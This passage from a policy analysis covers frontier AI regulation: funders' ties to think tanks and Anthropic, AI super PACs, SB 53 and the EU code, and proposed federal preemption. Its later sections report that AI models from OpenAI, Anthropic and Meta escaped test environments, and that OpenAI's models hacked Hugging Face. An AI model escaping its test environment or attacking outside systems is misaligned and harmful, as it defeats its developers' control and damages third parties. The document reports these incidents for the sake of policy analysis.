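| First Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy in government and think tanks | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND, for research on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

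CSET got almost all its funding from this source. RAND had other large clients, but Jason Matheny could spend both grants as he saw fit. CNAS also received several grants.

Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, joining its $124 million funding round in 2021. The critics' strongest objection is that he was funding research on how to regulate all AI developers while holding a stake in one of them. He told Politico in 2023 that he would put any returns back into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The charity, rather than Moskovitz himself, now stands to gain if Anthropic does well, so organizations that hope for its grants may still have a slight interest in Anthropic's success.

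The recipients all deny that the money affects their work. RAND said it has strict rules against funders influencing its analysis, CSET said it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and CNAS said it takes no institutional positions on policy. These statements are weak evidence of independence, because an organization that was influenced by its funders would say the same things.

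Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, made the more substantial argument that rules for frontier models put costs on rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would do the opposite, because only a few companies could cope with it. Levine's argument is plausible for the state laws, which put most duties on the largest companies, while Raji's is plausible for a license that every serious competitor had to obtain.

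Open Philanthropy gave away money from a Facebook fortune, and OpenAI was one of the recipients. In a letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz got the flow of money backwards by calling Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies".

### Who pays the bill sponsors

Encode says it doesn't accept money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. Its listed funders include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large investment round, does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode's rule doesn't cover investors, so some of its money may come indirectly from Tallinn.

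The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying affiliate sponsored SB 1047, received money from Open Philanthropy, as the table shows. This links the center to developers indirectly, through philanthropists, but it is not a payment from a developer.

OpenAI suspected that a different developer was backing Encode, and in 2025 it subpoenaed the group as part of its legal fight with xAI's Elon Musk. fundsforNGOs reports that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments but that Musk did not fund the group. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, objected especially to OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, saying the company had tried to weaken the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in lawsuits.

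### Government staff on outside payrolls

A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits and universities lend staff to the federal government and keep paying them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, has used the law to place technology fellows. In 2023, Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

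The most awkward case was Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, an idea OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt. The senator's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the plan, but said Blumenthal makes his own decisions.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program has no policy goals and does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document only partly supports his account. It said the program would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot would prefer the government to have its own permanent experts. Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it grew largely because Washington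 had so few such experts.

The Washington Examiner made a similar allegation about Ben Buchanan. Matheny, who had founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and recruited Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so he was ultimately paid by taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy. Buchanan said that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

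Buchanan helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration in 2025, when the limits were already in place, urging it to keep them. The letter shows that Anthropic agreed with Buchanan, but it is little evidence of why he held his views.

### Seats on Anthropic's trust

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company but choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named Matheny as one of the first five trustees in September 2023, while he was running RAND. He was therefore a trustee on October 30, when Biden signed the executive order that RAND had helped draft. RAND said that it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that Matheny was "financially disinterested".

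Matheny proposed the order's main reporting rule in April and June, before he was appointed an Anthropic trustee. The timing is weaker evidence of his independence than it seems, because Anthropic's board chose the trustees after a year-long search and may already have been talking to him.

He left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic's notice, which a commenter quotes under Stein-Perlman's forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, says he wanted to preempt conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz's letter, written nine months later, still described him as a trustee. The overlap lasted about three months, not the full year the letter implies. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, also resigned before joining the US AI Safety Institute.

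Other think tank leaders joined the trust after Matheny. Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, and in January 2026 it added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of Carnegie. The heads of three prominent think tanks that advise on AI policy have therefore helped oversee one developer. Stein-Perlman argues that the trust may have little real power, since a large enough majority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. But even if the trust were weak, a trustee could be cautious about criticizing Anthropic.

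Open Philanthropy had an even closer link. Luke Muehlhauser, its senior program officer for AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board while Open Philanthropy was funding research on AI regulation. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Muehlhauser later left the board to focus on his grantmaking. Holden Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, Fortune (2025) reported.

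### Where Carnegie's authors went

The expert study behind SB 53, which Cuéllar co-led, came out in June 2025, and he joined the trust seven months later. In August 2026 Anthropic hired him as its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). When he became a trustee, he planned to return to Stanford that summer, so he probably did not have this job in mind while advising California.

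*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie's November 2026 report on how to implement SB 53, names 13 writers and five advisers. According to its author notes, six of these 18 people had changed jobs since working on it.

| Person | Employer during the work | Employer at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball (adviser) | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |
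| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Carnegie | Coefficient Giving |
| Stephen Clare | Independent | Coefficient Giving |
| Michael Chen | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ada Lovelace Institute |

Two of the 18 people had gone to work for developers, two for the big funder, and one for the state agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. One report is a small sample, but that is a large share for a single project. The notes list each move, but they can't show whether anyone softened the wording in the hope of getting a job. The report does recommend more than SB 53 requires, including stronger outside evaluation of models and better reporting of serious incidents.

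### Super PACs and the Bores race

A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. NOTUS reports that it raised $50.3 million that year. Nearly all of it came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Meta put $45 million and $65 million into its own groups, according to Particle News' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*.

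Public First Action, a nonprofit with three affiliated PACs, is on the other side and wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded it. Anthropic (2026) gave the group $20 million in February and denied that the group's policies were for Anthropic's own benefit, since they would bring more scrutiny to companies like Anthropic. In July Anthropic gave another $20 million and said that neither donation could be used to influence an election. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) had described the first donation as money to back candidates.

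The restriction probably matters less than it sounds, because Anthropic's money for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). But by the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and less than a quarter of that had come from Anthropic.

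The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favor regulation spent about $19 million supporting him, most of it from Public First, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Bores lost the June 23 Democratic primary with 35.0% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39.1%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

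The result is weak evidence of whether voters want AI regulated, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He was also the favorite and had $10 million of help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. After winning, he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Calvin pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and credited the backlash for his rise. The $19 million spent on Bores's behalf presumably also contributed to it.

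Elsewhere the money had little visible effect. CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, but AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed in November. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. The spending may also have effects that are hard to see in election results. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that it is partly a signal to other politicians about what happens if they regulate AI.

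None of this money can explain the earlier laws, because Anthropic first gave to Public First Action in February 2026, after California and New York had acted. Public First Action was by then backing Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee, but she had led the Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Both she and Bores took their positions before the money came.

### Did they ever cross the developers?

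If Anthropic or OpenAI controlled an outside organization, that organization should rarely oppose what the company wanted. On several measures, both positions are public.

| Who | Link to a developer | Measure | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Moskovitz's grants; Matheny's later seat on Anthropic's trust | Licensing of advanced AI, 2023 | No with Anthropic, yes with OpenAI |
| Encode and the Center for AI Safety's affiliate | Funders with stakes in Anthropic | SB 1047, 2024 | No. They sponsored it, OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic sought to narrow it |
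| California's expert group | Cuéllar's later jobs | Limiting rules to large companies, 2025 | No. The experts were wary of this, and Anthropic proposed it |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET's funding | Chip export limits | Yes with Anthropic |
| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic | Transparency, export limits, opposition to weak preemption, 2026 | Yes with Anthropic |

Licensing is the clearest test of RAND's independence from Anthropic. By April 19, 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott had shown a detailed licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staffers, and in June Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. The same month, Anthropic's Jack Clark said publicly that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". RAND was therefore using money from one of Anthropic's investors to campaign for a policy that Anthropic did not want. Anthropic still made Matheny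 a trustee three months later.

This does not rule out that RAND was serving OpenAI, since Altman also wanted licensing. But RAND's ties to OpenAI were weaker. In his letter, Cruz mentions Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND and sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Alstott's proposal was already circulating in the month of Open Philanthropy's first 2023 grant, so that grant can hardly have paid for the proposal, though Alstott may have known the grant was coming.

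The sponsors of SB 1047 showed their independence more clearly, since they fought for the bill over OpenAI's opposition. The expert group's disagreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence of independence, because Cuéllar had no announced tie to the company at the time.

Public First Action fits the definition of an outside organization, but it does not pass the test of independence from Anthropic. Its priorities, as Anthropic describes them, match Anthropic's own, and it has no known record of opposing the company. Any future laws it helps to enact should therefore count partly as Anthropic's.

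The test can't detect influence that a funder gains by choosing whom to fund rather than by changing anyone's mind. The Washington Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Raji complained that the network's members were "so homogenous in their ideology" that they could coordinate better than researchers who worry about bias or privacy. On this account, RAND and CSET meant what they said, but Congress heard more from them because one wealthy couple shared their concerns. This criticism is more convincing than the one about developers, and it applies more to the choice of subject than to any particular clause.

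The distinction between philanthropists and developers may not last. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives. Coefficient already funds Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Encode's rule would stop it from taking an Anthropic executive's check, but it is less clear whether the rule would cover a grant from a foundation that several such executives had donated to.

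## What the laws and the code have changed, and whether they will last

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers that August. The New York and Illinois laws don't apply until January 2027, so any evidence of effects has to come from California and Europe. So far there is more evidence about what companies publish than about how they behave. The Trump administration and members of Congress are trying to override the state laws, so those laws may not last long enough to have much effect.

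### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

SB 53 did not create the safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects every public version Zhu could find of twelve developers' frameworks, shows that the companies subject to the law's main duties (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had all published one before 2026. The law could still have changed what the frameworks contain and how easily companies can back out of them.

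Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic wrote that much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years.

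The split matters because California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, while a promise in a voluntary policy is much harder to enforce. A cautious company could therefore keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document. But when Anthropic revised its voluntary policy in 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework, which probably made them easier to enforce. Zhu found that Anthropic never told readers where those commitments had gone when it explained the revision.

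Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Zhu's results suggest that it has not done so yet. He compared successive versions of the frameworks and listed every change that affected how a commitment binds the company, such as a narrower scope or a weaker verb. He then checked whether a reader could have learned of the change from the company's own explanation of the revision.

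Companies did not disclose 252 of 392 changes, or 64%. In about half of these cases, the company mentioned the type of commitment but not how it had changed. If those count as disclosed, the undisclosed share falls to 30%. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a danger threshold partly by whether AI could double the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. It later announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but it had dropped both the doubling and the dates.

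The share of undisclosed changes was 60% in the three revisions that companies finished before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five they finished afterwards. The later group includes Microsoft and the Korean company Naver, which may not be subject to the law's main duties. Without them, the later figure is 64%, still higher than before the law took effect. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. Zhu also relied on AI models for much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently.

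SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes but not to list them, so Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Anthropic has published marked-up texts for five of the seven revisions of its voluntary policy, but not for the largest, which had 86 material changes. It has also taken down three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so readers can't check its list of changes against them.

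The law is more likely to have affected Meta's framework. The framework's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, more than any other revision Zhu traced, and strengthened slightly more of the existing ones than it weakened. Meta has not signed the EU code, which makes SB 53 a more likely cause, but the company must still obey the AI Act and may have wanted a fuller framework for its own reasons.

xAI made 44 material changes to its framework between December 2025 and June 2026 and published no explanation. If this is the document xAI uses to comply with SB 53, it may have broken the law. Zhu doesn't accuse it of doing so, and California doesn't appear to have acted.

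### The first alleged violation

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes in AI companies' policies, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that this was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

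OpenAI disputed the allegation and was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California’s new AI law* (2026). The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No investigation or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since.

The attorney general may have found nothing wrong, or may have doubted that the state would win. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Companies can write commitments loosely enough that both the state and the company would have a reasonable case, and no court has yet interpreted such a commitment under this law.

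That the complaint came from an outside organization also reflects a weakness in SB 53. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Groups like the Midas Project do some of the work that auditors would have done if the legislature had kept the audit clause, but they can't demand a company's internal records.

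### Why the Hugging Face incident was not reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53, so the public learned of them because the companies chose to disclose them. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

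SB 53 mostly defines an incident by the harm it causes. A developer must report a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at a technology company can be very serious without coming near either standard.

The clause on deception is the only one that doesn't require harm. It might cover a model that escapes a test, but the state would have to show that the model deceived its developer and that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

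The definition that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would probably have covered the incident, because it included critical failures of a developer's controls even if nobody was hurt. But the final New York and Illinois laws resemble California's on this point, so a similar incident in 2027 might not be reportable in any of the three states.

Senator Wiener concluded that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. He is defending his own bill, but he has a point, because the bill's requirements to secure a model and be able to shut it down would have applied during testing. Its ban on risky releases would not have helped, because the danger arose before release. No one can know whether OpenAI's precautions under SB 1047 would have been enough.

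State officials could still pressure OpenAI without a frontier AI law. On August 4, a group of attorneys general wrote to the company, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), criticizing its failure to check that its test environment was secure. Iowa has no law like SB 53. But such a letter comes after an incident is public, whereas under a reporting duty, companies are supposed to tell officials about incidents they haven't heard of.

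When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 that August, it was the first major developer to request changes to the law, according to Constantin. Its fairly narrow proposal would have developers monitor for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not a model that escaped without attacking anyone or that interfered only with OpenAI's own systems.

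The public doesn't know how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first annual report. According to the Governor of California, models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms in dozens of recent incidents. If most of these incidents hurt nobody, the official count could be close to zero even though the problem is common.

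Officials may not learn much from the reports. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires each report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. This is enough to alert the state, but officials would need to ask for more information to find out what went wrong.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. OpenAI said the new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that safety frameworks can slow development. SB 53 may have played a part, since it requires a company to follow its published framework, but two of OpenAI's models had just escaped, so it had plenty of reason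 to pause without a law.

### The EU code after August 2026

It is too early to judge the EU rules by their penalties. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, four months ago, and an investigation of a large company can easily take longer than that. Developers already had to obey the AI Act before August, but the office could not fine them.

The code is better designed than SB 53 to catch quiet revisions. Zhu notes that signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year and send the AI Office each update with a log of how and why the framework changed. The office could therefore measure undisclosed weakening at every signatory. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it does, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries. xAI, for instance, signed the safety chapter and may have sent the office an explanation that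 it never published.

The code's rule on incidents is also broader, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI has signed the code, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face could fall under it, though it is less clear how the rule applies to a model the company has not yet released in Europe.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software for screening job applicants, but not the duties on general-purpose models that the code covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law. Congress can't override the EU rules, so if it overrode the state laws, frontier developers that sell in Europe would still need a safety framework,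 but Americans would lose the right to read the full text.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, after the Senate voted 99–1 in July to drop the proposed moratorium. According to CSIS, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and set out possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had proposed considering a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. It also suggested that the Federal Communications Commission check whether state rules interfered with the commission's work.

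The order can't repeal a state law, so the Justice Department's task force has to convince a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The second argument is hard to make about frontier AI because Congress has passed no law on the safety of these models. The government could instead argue that a state is regulating commerce far beyond its borders, or that forcing companies to publish safety documents violates their freedom of speech. NetChoice raised the speech objection against the RAISE Act before Hochul signed it.

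The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026, and its governor planned to strengthen it.

Threats to funding can deter legislators without a court ruling, but there is little sign of that here. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and the following summer Illinois enacted a stricter law with almost no opposition. CSIS lists frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the Michigan bill would make audits mandatory. Other legislatures may have been more cautious, but bills that nobody introduced are hard to count.

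In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. Such a law would threaten the state laws much more than the executive order does, because Congress clearly has the power to override them.

### What the federal bills would keep and remove

Two main proposals in 2026 combined federal safety rules with preemption of state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, on June 4. It would block state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In return, it would require audits of frontier developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also write existing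 federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

The freeze would apply only to laws on "development", so it would spare many state rules on how people use AI, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 fit that category almost exactly. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, the freeze would last until early 2030 and cover the first two years of Illinois's audits. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, even though Trahan was a co-author. A safety group also said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

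The second proposal came out of negotiations among Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

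| | House draft | Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Laws on AI development, for three years | State AI laws, with the exact scope unpublished |
| Main duty on developers | Audits twice a year | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Power to stop a release | None reported | Yes, subject to appeal in court |
| Last known stage | Draft, published June 4, 2026 | Under negotiation, with no published text |

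The Senate proposal would go much further than any state law now in force and is closer to the vetoed SB 1047. But the senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the Senate bill as still the most likely route to federal action that year. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to happen in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. He had already canceled one committee session before the August recess to focus on child safety. In mid-November, Newsom was still attacking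 the federal government for failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI.

Obernolte's narrower bill to give CAISI a legal basis had advanced furthest, with unanimous approval from the House science committee in June. It deals with a federal testing body, so Congress could pass it without settling the dispute over state laws.

### Whether state laws are a model for Congress or a target

CSIS argues that state laws could become a model for a federal one. It compared nine state bills, international agreements and company proposals, and found that they all included a safety framework, publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. It also found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had passed. In Carnegie's report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues also expect California's experience to provide evidence for federal policy.

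Some on the right support this. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic has also asked Congress for a national law similar to SB 53, and Congress could easily adopt one because large companies already follow these rules.

But if Congress copied SB 53 and overrode other state AI laws, safety advocates would probably lose more than they gained. The largest developers already have to comply with SB 53, so the federal copy would add little, while New York's power to make new rules and Illinois's audits would disappear. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore argues that SB 53 is too weak to be the national standard, and quotes Newsom's own comment that it "does a little, not enough".

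The House draft is evidence that stricter state provisions can also reach Congress. It appeared eight days after the Illinois legislature voted to require annual audits, and it would require audits twice as often. A draft that long must have been started before the final vote in Illinois, so Obernolte and Trahan may have taken the idea from the earlier state bills or from the same advocates, but Illinois at least made mandatory audits look politically possible.

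The opposing argument is that state laws provoke federal preemption. Each new law adds to the industry's complaint about a patchwork and gives companies that operate nationwide more to gain from a single rule. This is less convincing as a criticism of the frontier laws in particular, because the House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, before any state had enacted one. States were considering hundreds of AI bills on other subjects, and the industry would have wanted relief from those anyway.

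State laws may even make a strong federal law more likely, because safety advocates can offer companies the preemption they want in exchange for accepting federal duties. Both 2026 proposals offer that kind of bargain. Concern about the models themselves also added pressure. CSIS reports that the White House became much more worried about frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The escapes followed in July.

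The reported Senate terms would probably be worth the loss of the three state laws if the government got real power to block releases and the staff to use it. Another disclosure law would not be worth accepting preemption. Even if Congress writes a strong duty, a later administration might not enforce it, and the states could no longer step in.

For now, delay favors the states, because their laws stay in force unless Congress preempts them. Preemption needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will be enforcing their laws as well.
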